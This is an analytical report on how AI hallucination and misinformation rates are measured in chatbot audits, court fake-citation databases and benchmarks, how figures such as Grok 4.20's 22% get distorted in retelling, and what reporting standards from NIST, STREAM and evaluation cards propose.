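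The chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, a reply had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. According to Abu-Fadel, the chatbots did not challenge the narrative at all in 12 of 180 replies (7%). The remaining replies, nearly a fifth, were muddled. In one of NPR's examples, Meta AI was asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the numbers.

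Search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), where failure meant that every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The 8-point gap is only slightly wider than the margin of error for independent replies, and these replies were not independent because they covered only 15 narratives. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries mostly debunked the claims, while Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed.

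Google objected that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the 7% as a rate for chatbots in general, but it doesn't undermine the comparison with search engines, which were given the same questions. The 45% from the broadcasters and the 35% from NewsGuard have no such baseline, so they don't show whether someone who switched from chatbots back to search would be better informed.

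### Full Fact's 22 questions

Two days before NPR published its favourable result, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that chatbots were "spouting misinformation" about fake images, wars and royal quarrels. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that its trial found dozens of major errors, but that count means little without the number of replies. The trial also concerned false claims that were already circulating, and its mix of claims differed from NPR's.

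Full Fact then began a more systematic test. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored the replies on five criteria:

- factuality
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
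- timeliness
- consistency over time and across wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation

Many of the chatbots' answers in Full Fact's benchmark were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots gave outdated information as current, several presented a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, and one failed to give a coherent answer. The trade site Disrupts mentioned only the failures in its headline, *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

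Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces as many as 7,700 replies from the five models that Disrupts mentions, or 1,540 per model. If those were 1,540 different questions, the margin of error at a rate of 50% would be 2.5 points. For 22 questions asked once, it is 21 points. Repeating the questions shows how stable each answer is but barely narrows that margin. Full Fact can therefore establish that a chatbot changes its answer from one day to the next, that it gets a particular rule about benefits or voting wrong, and roughly when an update fixed the mistake. It can't establish how often chatbots are wrong about civic matters, or which of two similar chatbots is more accurate in general.

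Full Fact plans more reports over the coming year, so its audit could become one of the few with a usable trend. But it publishes its questions and model answers, which lets companies fix those specific responses. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google told NPR that it had already updated some responses. If companies correct the 22 answers in the same way, later scores will rise without any wider improvement. Full Fact could detect this by adding some unpublished questions, like those in AA-Omniscience.

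Audits in other fields have the same limits. Houston (2026) reports in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of five chatbots' answers to medical questions were "highly problematic". The broadcasters also found significant inaccuracies in 20% of news answers, but the two audits used different judges, questions and standards, so the matching figures are no reason to think that chatbots are wrong a fifth of the time. OpenAI's rate of major errors for gpt-5-thinking on ChatGPT-like prompts was far lower.

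### Invented citations in court

An audit puts questions to a chatbot to look for mistakes, while an incident count records mistakes that have already caused trouble. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, leaves out most mere allegations and doesn't attempt to cover all fake citations.

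The total was 129 around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. Charlotin had 1,352 cases by April 2026. On 12 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill.

New cases per month are a better guide than the running total, which can only go up. A 17-fold rise in the total does not mean the problem grew 17-fold. Charlotin added over 30 cases in May 2025, an average of somewhat more than 110 a month between then and April 2026, and roughly 140 a month from April to October. The monthly number was still rising in 2026, but much more slowly than the year before. Even these figures mix new decisions with older ones that Charlotin found late. A decision can also come months after the filing, which may itself have been written with an old model.

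Counts also depend on which cases the compiler includes. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reached 100 British cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* by including suspected as well as confirmed cases.

Still, the database is better evidence of harm than any benchmark. Each entry is a real case in which somebody relied on an invented authority and a judge had to address it. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these people were representing themselves, often because they couldn't get a lawyer. No benchmark would have shown who was harmed. The total is also close to a minimum, because it omits fake citations that neither the other side nor the judge noticed.

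### Incident databases and press attention

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. It covers more than false answers, including deepfakes and accidents with self-driving cars, so the rise is not evidence about hallucinations in particular. It also relies largely on news reports, and editors may be more interested in a chatbot's mistake if they have recently covered another.

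The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. When newspapers covered NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, the monitor logged the coverage as an "AI incident", titled *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), because the articles described chatbots spreading falsehoods. Under that rule, a year with more audits will have more logged incidents, even if every audit finds an improvement.

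### Why a count can rise while the error rate falls

The number of court cases in a database is the product of several quantities:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with a fake citation × share of those that a court writes about and the compiler finds

An invented example shows what can happen when all three change:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
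| Share with a fake citation | 1% | 0.4% |
| Filings with a fake citation | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share that end up in the database | 10% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 1,600 |

Recorded cases rise 16-fold and actual cases rise fourfold, while the risk in any one filing falls by 60%. The problem has therefore got worse from a court clerk's point of view, even though AI has become safer for a lawyer deciding whether to use it.

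There are signs that lawyers are using AI more and that courts are catching more of the fake citations it produces. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges have become more alert, and some have mentioned Charlotin's database in their decisions. The rate at which fake citations reach filings also differs from a model's hallucination rate, because a careful lawyer removes them before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that at least one US state has changed its court rules to make filers verify that the authorities they cite exist. Such a rule could reduce the number of fakes in filings even if the models stayed the same.

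To turn the count into a rate, researchers would need exposure data, a record of how often people used AI in a way that could have caused the harm. Road-safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven for the same reason. For court filings, the ideal data would include how many filings people wrote with AI, how many citations each contained, and which model and version produced them. The survey of summer associates gives only the share who use AI at all. Courts can't easily supply the rest, a difficulty reflected in the title of Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter*.

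Researchers could avoid part of the problem by randomly sampling each year's court filings and checking whether every cited case exists, much as Yin checked the references in scientific papers. This would estimate the share of all filings with a fake citation, and press attention would not affect the result. Filings from before 2022 would show how many wrong citations lawyers produced without chatbots. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, already builds free tools that check citations against court records, so much of the checking could be automated. To find out whether AI had become more reliable, researchers would still need to know which filings people wrote with it.

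## How figures change in the retelling and what readers believe

Few people read a leaderboard or an audit themselves. They see its figures in an article, a newsletter or a summary, often after several writers have shortened the explanation. The denominator is easy to cut because it takes a clause to state, as in "of the questions the model did not answer correctly".

### How 22% became one response in five

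At its release, the test version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis had measured on AA-Omniscience. The firm's announcement, which Kuzevska quotes, gave the rate as 22% and included the condition "When Grok did not know the answer". The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* kept the condition, reporting that the model was wrong about one in five times "when it didn't have the answer".

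The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), then included the figure. The body of its *Responsible AI* (2026) chapter names AA-Omniscience and gives hallucination rates from 22% to 94% for 26 models. It explains how the test awards points but doesn't mention that the rate leaves out correct answers. The next page describes a separate test, KaBLE, which checks whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

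One of the highlights listed at the start of the chapter combines results from the two tests without naming either. Under the heading "AI models struggle to tell the difference between knowledge and belief", it gives the range of 22% to 94% for "a new accuracy benchmark" and then the KaBLE results. Stanford HAI repeats this text on the chapter's web page, which more people probably see than the full chapter.

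The United Nations University's summary, *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, wrongly attributes the range to a benchmark "testing whether models can distinguish knowledge from mere belief", although that is the natural reading of the highlight. *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), from the business site MyBusinessFuture, avoids that mistake but makes another by telling companies that even the best model gives incorrect answers in "roughly one out of five responses".

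| Source | Meaning given to the 22% |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's announcement | Wrong answers when Grok 4.20 did not know the answer |
| The Decoder | The same |
| Stanford HAI, body of the chapter | A hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, with no denominator |
| Stanford HAI, highlight | A hallucination rate on an unnamed benchmark, under a heading about belief |
| UNU | A hallucination rate on a test of knowledge and belief |
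| MyBusinessFuture | Wrong answers among all responses |

The last reading is wrong because the 22% rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. Grok 4.20 could have been wrong on one question in five only if it answered no more than about 9% of the questions correctly (22% of the remaining 91% is 20%). Its predecessor, Grok 4, answered 39% correctly when the benchmark launched. If Grok 4.20 did equally well, it gave wrong answers to about 13% of all questions. Even that figure would not apply to "responses" in general, because the benchmark's questions are deliberately hard.

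The model with the lowest hallucination rate was not the best model on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, 33, on the April 2026 leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, and its hallucination rate in the Index was 50%. Together these figures imply that it answered about 55% of all questions correctly and about 22% wrongly. "One in five" was therefore roughly true of the top-scoring model, but only by coincidence, because the 22% in the article was a different model's hallucination rate, which is not a share of all questions. By April 2026, a newer version of Grok 4.20 had also lowered the record hallucination rate to 17%.

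Voss made the same mistake as MyBusinessFuture, writing that the best model in the Index "still hallucinated on roughly 22%" of the questions. A reader who compared this figure with Voss's 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon would also be comparing different versions of the test, since the Index used the original questions and Carbon was tested on version 1.1.

The range gives a poor idea of the typical model. Fifteen of the 26 rates in the Index were between 82% and 94%, and only five were below 40%. One of those five belonged to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had answered just 16% of the questions correctly at launch. Stanford HAI wrote that a lower rate implies a model that is "more knowledgeable or better at knowing when it is unsure", but only the second description fits Haiku.

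### A test of belief, reported backwards

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced KaBLE in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), where they ran it on 15 models, and later extended it to 24. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In the task behind the Index's most striking figures, the user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it: "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes, whether or not p is true.

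Suppose a user writes, "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" A model that replies that the capital is Canberra is factually correct but hasn't answered the question. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release for the published study, the models tended to fail in this way, correcting the user instead of acknowledging the belief. The task does not measure a hallucination rate, because a model can fail it without making anything up.

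GPT-4o scored 98.2% when the user's belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek's R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. UNU described these drops as the result of a different comparison in the same study, between false beliefs held by a third party and false beliefs held by the user. The highlight in the Index mentions that comparison directly after the GPT-4o and R1 figures.

Some retellings reversed KaBLE's finding that the models corrected people's false beliefs without being asked. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* told journalists that all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief", directly above a copy of the press release that reported the opposite. MyBusinessFuture wrote that a model often "silently adopts" a user's false assumption, and warned of AI agreeing with a customer who is wrong. The studies of flattery did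 find that models sometimes give in to users, but KaBLE is evidence of a different fault. A company that acted on MyBusinessFuture's article would guard against too much agreement rather than unrequested corrections.

The wording of the press release may have contributed to the mistake. Its opening sentence says that models "may not reliably acknowledge a user's incorrect beliefs". A quick reader could take "acknowledge" to mean "notice", and a model that failed to notice a false belief would leave it uncorrected. The Index's highlight was no clearer, since it reported that performance "collapses" without explaining the task.

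The real fault matters more in some uses than in others. The press release gives the example of a mental health doctor, who may need to acknowledge a patient's false belief to make a diagnosis. But most people who mention a false belief to a chatbot would probably be better off if it corrected them, and hardly anyone asks a chatbot whether they believe what they have just said.

The highlight also used the present tense for old results. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, almost two years before Stanford HAI published the Index on 13 April 2026. The study classed GPT-4o and later models as newer, and they did better than older models. They averaged 62.6% against 52.5% on false beliefs held by the user, and 95% against 79% on false beliefs held by someone else. Stanford HAI could as fairly have chosen the heading "Models are getting better at telling belief from fact", although neither heading would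 have described models from 2026.

### New articles mistaken for new models

The Index also compares Vectara's hallucination rates across two years. The top models had rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in the previous edition and 1.8% to 5.4% in the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI cautioned that the new results "reflect a different set of models" but did not mention that Vectara had replaced its articles in November 2025. The chapter still describes the test as using news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, although the new set includes legal, medical and financial texts.

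At least one model appears on both versions of the leaderboard, so a change of models can't account for the rise. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reported that Ant Group's Finix S1-32B led the 16 October 2025 leaderboard with a rate of 0.6%. The same model leads in the Index with 1.8%, three times as high, most likely because the articles were harder and the grader stricter.

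Stanford HAI included a caveat that would make a careful reader hesitate to call the rise a trend, but it attributed the rise to the wrong cause. A reader who accepted the caveat could still conclude that the leading models of 2026 summarise less faithfully than those of 2025, even though the two sets of figures can't be compared.

### Other misreadings

The newsletter item *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro, which is impossible under the definition it gives. The error is in the definition rather than the figures, and readers could have found it from the item itself. The rate is correctly calculated as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. For Gemini 3 Pro, 88% of the remaining 46% is about 40% of all questions, and 54 minus 40 is close to the net score of 13 that the item also reports.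 Claude Opus 4.5, with 43% accuracy and a 58% rate, was wrong on about 33% of all questions, which gives a net score of 10, again as reported.

Even an accurate writer can misstate the definition. The Decoder described the rate as the share of false responses among "all incorrect attempts", which, taken literally, would always be 100%, because every incorrect attempt is a false response. It then added that a high value indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance, which is close to what the rate measures.

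Voss's statement that Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time" also left out the denominator. Other writers drew opposite conclusions from the model's results. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, wrote that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon, Google's previous model. Six days later, the headline of Martindale's (2026) *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate".

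Artificial Analysis had published figures for both models at high effort, from which the last column of this table follows.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2.1% |

Franzen's statement was correct. Martindale's headline was wrong for this setting, where Carbon ranked second to Argon, though Carbon's rate at medium effort is also 4%. Neither of them explained what the change meant for someone using the model at high effort. For every 100 of these questions, Carbon gave about ten more right answers than Argon and two or three more wrong ones.

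The source credited for a figure can also change. *Is AI Getting Dumber?*, Boyle's article on a film review site, reported that "a new study" had found chatbots becoming more prone to hallucinations, and that the Times had found o3's rate of 33% on PersonQA. OpenAI had published the rates itself, and there was no new study. Boyle quoted the Times secondhand, from PC Gamer. A reader would reasonably take this for independent research into chatbots in general, and would not learn that the test came from OpenAI, whose own models did badly on it.

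These examples don't measure how common such errors are. Most of them make AI look less reliable than the original result did, but that doesn't show that journalists tend to err in that direction, since Martindale's headline made AI look more reliable. To estimate how often writers misquote hallucination rates, researchers would have to sample articles without knowing in advance whether they contain a mistake.

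### Studies that measure exaggeration

Researchers have done this for health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, together with the scientific papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

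- advice to readers that was more direct than the paper's
- a claim of cause and effect that was stronger than the paper's, where the research had found only a correlation
- a conclusion about people from research on animals, cells or simulations that the paper had not drawn

The researchers rated the causal claims in each text on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A news story counted as exaggerated if its main statement ranked above the paper's. Scientists exaggerate in papers too, so this method probably underestimates the problem.

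Between 33% and 40% of the press releases exaggerated, depending on the kind of exaggeration. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release did. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated.

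| Kind of exaggeration | 2011, press release exaggerated | 2011, press release did not | 2014–15, press release exaggerated | 2014–15, press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Conclusions about people from non-human research | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news held up for causal claims and for conclusions about people, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect the cause is their definition of exaggerated advice. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist warns readers not to eat too much of it, the warning counts as exaggeration because it isn't in the paper.

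These results are easy to misquote. Sumner and colleagues reported that the odds of an exaggerated causal claim in the news were 20 times higher when the press release exaggerated. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When the press release exaggerated, 81% of news stories contained an exaggerated causal claim, which is odds of about 4.3. When it didn't, 18% did, which is odds of about 0.22. The first odds are roughly 20 times the second, but 81% is only 4.5 times 18%, so a headline saying that exaggeration was "20 times more likely" would overstate the difference.

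Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but most of the exaggerated stories seem to have followed a press release with the same kind of exaggeration. Applying the 2011 percentages to the number of stories in each group gives an estimate of between 70% and 85%. This doesn't prove that the press releases were the cause. A scientist who overstated a finding to the press office may have done the same in interviews, and scientists, press officers and journalists may all be inclined to exaggerate certain findings.

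Exaggeration also didn't clearly make news coverage more likely. Of the press releases with an exaggerated causal claim, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the later British study, the figures were 57% and 56%. Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so the question isn't settled.

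The pattern also appears outside universities. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* applied the method to 534 press releases about papers in journals such as Nature and The Lancet, and Bratton and colleagues describe the results as broadly similar. Publicity about the problem may have helped a little. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that overstated causal claims in press releases fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues published their results. Overstated claims in news stories also fell, but by too little to rule out chance, and other changes between the two years could explain the improvement in the press releases.

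#### How far this applies to AI tests

In AI news, a company's launch post or a tester's announcement serves as the press release. The retelling of the 22% fits the pattern that Sumner and colleagues found. The Decoder kept the condition that was in the announcement it worked from, while UNU merged two tests because it relied on a highlight that had already merged them. But we can't tell from one case how strong the link is for AI.

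The coding scheme for health news would also miss many errors about AI, because it looks for wording that is stronger than the original, such as "causes" in place of "is linked to". A writer who copies "22%" exactly but drops the denominator changes what the figure means without using stronger wording. A comparable study of AI coverage could take every article published over several months that quotes an AA-Omniscience rate, record whether it gives the denominator, the test version and the effort setting, and compare it with the announcement its writer used. No such study appears to exist, so nobody can say whether the errors described above are typical.

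### What headlines do to readers

A misleading headline can influence people even when they read the article beneath it. In experiments published in 2014, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues gave people news articles under headlines that stressed either the main point or a secondary one. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly over the past year but fallen over the past decade, and its headline announced either the rise or the decline. With factual articles like this one, the headline affected what people remembered, even though the text was the same. With opinion pieces, a misleading headline affected the conclusions readers drew.

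The burglary article resembles the spring 2025 reports about AI. The Week, for instance, put the recent rise in its headline and mentioned the earlier decline only in the article. If readers responded as they did to the burglary article, many would have remembered the recent rise better than the longer decline. People who saw only the headline would not have learned about the decline from it. The experiments don't show how long such an effect lasts, or whether it persists after a later headline reports the opposite trend.

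Small changes in wording may matter less than writers assume. Bratton and colleagues report that, in research by Adams and others, readers did not consistently distinguish between "might increase", "is linked to" and "is associated with". Changing a headline from "hallucinations are getting worse" to "hallucinations may be getting worse" might therefore leave many readers with much the same belief. Naming the models or the task changes the claim itself rather than its certainty, and could have a larger effect, but the research on causal wording did not test that.

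### What surveys ask

The opinion survey questions that get the most attention don't cover whether people think AI is becoming more or less accurate. UNU repeats several results from the Index's chapter on public opinion. Across the countries surveyed, the share of people who say AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%, while the share who say it makes them nervous also rose, to 52%. In another comparison, 73% of experts but 23% of the public expected AI to improve how people do their jobs.

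None of these figures measures what people believe about AI's accuracy. Someone who thinks chatbots make fewer mistakes than they used to may be more nervous about them, because more accurate systems could replace more workers. A person can also expect benefits from a tool that is often wrong. Optimism and nervousness have both risen, which shows that one general attitude is a poor guide to another.

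MyBusinessFuture reported that in the Index's survey of businesses, the share of companies that called inaccuracy their "top" AI risk rose from 60% to 74% in a year. That description can't be right, because 72% named cybersecurity and 63% named compliance, and the three figures add up to 209%. Companies could evidently name several risks, and they named inaccuracy most often.

The rise in concern does not show that companies saw AI becoming less accurate. Companies that use AI for more important work have more to lose from each mistake, even if mistakes become rarer. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations with any AI incident was 8% in both years. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, so the problem may have worsened for them. But these incidents include every kind of harm, from injuries to breaches of intellectual property, and greater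 use of AI could explain the increase.

To measure beliefs about the trend, a survey would have to ask about it directly, for example whether chatbots give more false answers than a year ago, fewer, or about as many, with "don't know" as an option. It would also help to ask how often people use chatbots and for what, because daily users may judge from experience while others rely on the news.

### The missing experiment

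No published experiment appears to have tested how headlines about AI benchmarks affect beliefs about whether AI is becoming more reliable. The argument that such headlines mislead the public therefore rests on indirect evidence. Writers sometimes misstate benchmark results, exaggeration in health news tends to accompany exaggeration in press releases, and misleading headlines can affect what people remember. These findings make the effect plausible but don't show how large it is. Many people may forget a benchmark headline within a day, or trust their own experience with a chatbot instead.

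Researchers could run the experiment with two true headlines about Claude Fable 5.1. One would report that its hallucination rate was nine points higher than Fable 5's, and the other that its wrong answers rose by fewer than two per 100 questions. They would randomly assign people to three groups, show each headline to one group and an unrelated story to the third, and ask everyone whether AI is becoming more or less reliable. If about half of people would otherwise answer "less", each group would need roughly 1,570 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two groups. Asking again after two weeks would show whether any effect lasts.

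Headlines can affect what readers do as well as what they believe. A headline that makes people too pessimistic about AI might still lead them to check a chatbot's answers more often and catch more of its mistakes. A reassuring headline could be accurate and still lead them to check less often and miss more mistakes. Researchers could measure this by having participants complete a task with a chatbot, planting a few errors in its answers, and recording how many they catch.

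## Reporting rules and the evidence for them

Rules for reporters alone would not prevent many of the mistakes described above, because those mistakes began in the source material. The Decoder kept the condition on Grok 4.20's 22% when it worked from an announcement that stated it, while UNU worked from a highlight that omitted it. Developers and leaderboards therefore need to publish results in a form that is hard to misquote, and reporters need to avoid claiming more than those results support.

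### What developers should publish

A developer that reports a hallucination rate should also publish how many questions the model got right, partly right and wrong, and how many it declined. Anyone can then calculate the rate with whichever denominator they need. When OpenAI released o3, it gave only the shares of right and wrong answers, so readers had to work out that o1 had declined more than a third of the questions.

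Readers also need enough detail to judge the test:

- the questions, or a representative sample of them
- the exact model version, its effort setting, the instructions it received and whether it could search the web
- who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader agrees with people
- the number of questions and runs, with a margin of error

If a developer publishes every question, other developers can train on them, so publishing a sample is usually better. But outsiders can't find mistakes in an answer key they can't see. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the agent study by Rabanser and colleagues, describes a customer-service test with errors in its answer key. Some agents completed tasks correctly and confidently but were marked wrong, so they looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost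 every agent's predictability score improved.

An independent body could also hold the test questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that interpret images.

Developers should keep running an old test for at least one release after they introduce its replacement. This takes little work because the questions and the grader already exist. OpenAI, for example, left PersonQA out of the GPT-5 system card.

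### What leaderboards should do when a test changes

Artificial Analysis handled the change to AA-Omniscience v1.1 well. Its leaderboard has a chart of models' net scores on the old and new versions, with a note that the lower scores reflect "the dataset change, not model regression". A reporter who takes a number from the chart will probably see the note, but might miss it if it appeared only on a separate methods page.

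The chart covers only the net score, so readers can't use it to link old and new hallucination rates. A leaderboard's publisher should also give the test a new version number whenever the questions, grader or instructions change. Artificial Analysis didn't do this when it changed the grader in August 2026.

Leaderboard operators should also run some older models on the new version before developers withdraw those models. Suppose an older model scored 40 on the old questions and 30 on the new ones. A newer model that scores 35 on the new questions has done better, although its score is below the older model's 40. Operators can't correct for this by adding 10 points to every new score, because dropping easy questions lowers a strong model's score more than that of a weak model, which had missed some of them anyway.

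### What reporters should write

- Name the test and the task, and say so if a company tested its own model.
- Say "of what" for every percentage, as in "4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly".
- Give the change per 100 questions next to any relative change, such as "60% fewer errors".
- Check a second test of a different kind, such as a source-based test to go with a recall test. If the two disagree, or no second test exists, tell readers.
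- Write "getting worse" or "getting better" only if comparable models from at least three dates took the same test and the results moved in one direction.

The rule requires three dates because two results can easily differ by chance. If models weren't changing, the second result would be higher than the first half the time. Three results can fall in six orders, only one of which rises steadily, so chance alone would produce a steady rise one time in six. With four results, it would do so one time in 24.

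Even a steady rise over three dates is weak evidence of improvement when a reporter can choose among many tests. If ten unrelated tests are each run on three dates and the models aren't changing, there is an 84% chance that at least one test will show a steady rise. The reporter should therefore choose the test before looking at the trend, or report the results of the other tests too.

### Existing standards

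Several organisations have published guidance on parts of these rules, mostly for people who run tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The draft gives voluntary advice on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comment, it tells testers to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages. NIST took comments until 31 March and does not appear to have published a final version.

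The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further and warn against treating a rise in accuracy as a rise in reliability. They point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone. The same warning would help headline writers, who often use "better" to mean either more accurate or more reliable.

In a separate document, AI 800-3, NIST has proposed a statistical method for calculating error bars. The method uses generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in difficulty between questions. NIST applied it to results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Reporters can ask for the margin of error without understanding the method, and a simple margin is much better than none.

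NIST's newer guidance covers other kinds of testing. NIST (2026) took comments on its TEVV-Athlon testing framework until October. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST announced a draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people do a task, so they may be more informative about practical use than a quiz score.

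An international group of government bodies has also agreed on guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and is for independent testers. It asks them to:

- use the same grader and scoring rules whenever they compare models
- check automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample
- report uncertainty
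- record the model version, the provider and the settings
- label versions of a test consistently, for example with a three-part number whose first part changes after a major redesign and whose last part changes after a bug fix

Under such a scheme, changing the grader would presumably change at least the middle number. The guidance allows different instructions for different models when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. That is sensible for measuring capability, but reporters should know about it because ordinary users rarely write the best possible prompt. The network, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya, deliberately left the interpretation of results out of the guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as the network's first such document, so later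 ones may cover interpretation.

#### STREAM and what companies report

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present a checklist for the reports that companies publish about their models. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. Version 1 covers tests of whether a model knows things that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of its 28 criteria would suit a hallucination test equally well. To meet them, a company must report an example question, the number of questions, how the grader works, the exact model version, and the uncertainty and number of runs. It must also state what result would prove its conclusion wrong. The checklist doesn't require companies to repeat earlier tests, so a company could meet every criterion and still leave readers unable to see a trend.

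Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied fully or partly. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the results don't show whether companies have since adopted it. The three reports were also among the most detailed at the time, so typical reports were probably worse.

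Reed and colleagues give an example of how a missing detail can hide progress. OpenAI tested o3 and o1 on questions about virology laboratory work, asking the models to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends the harder task of picking all the correct answers. When it tested the models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reporter who relied on OpenAI's figures could have written that o3, the newer model, was no better than o1.

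#### Evaluation cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects published results and shows what is missing from them, rather than asking testers to fill in another form. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test.

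These omissions don't mean that 96.5% of results are unreliable. The settings most often left out were the maximum length of a response and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. They matter to someone repeating a test, but a reader can understand a score without them. Some settings may also be missing because of how the system collects results, since software that copies scores from a leaderboard can miss settings listed on another page.

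For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both developers and outsiders had reported results. Outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings for these pairs on average, while developers supplied none. Independent checks are rare, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of all pairs.

How often the parties disagree depends on which cases are counted. Scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs that several parties had reported, but in 51.9% of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure. The second figure better reflects how often two organisations disagree when they measure the same thing, although the 181 cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. The threshold also doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these disagreements could be due to chance.

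Evaluation cards could be useful to journalists because they have a plain-language mode, which Reuel and colleagues designed for regulators and other non-technical readers. This mode shows what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use, and reports missing settings in sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The researchers plan to connect the system to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, but they have not yet tested its usability systematically.

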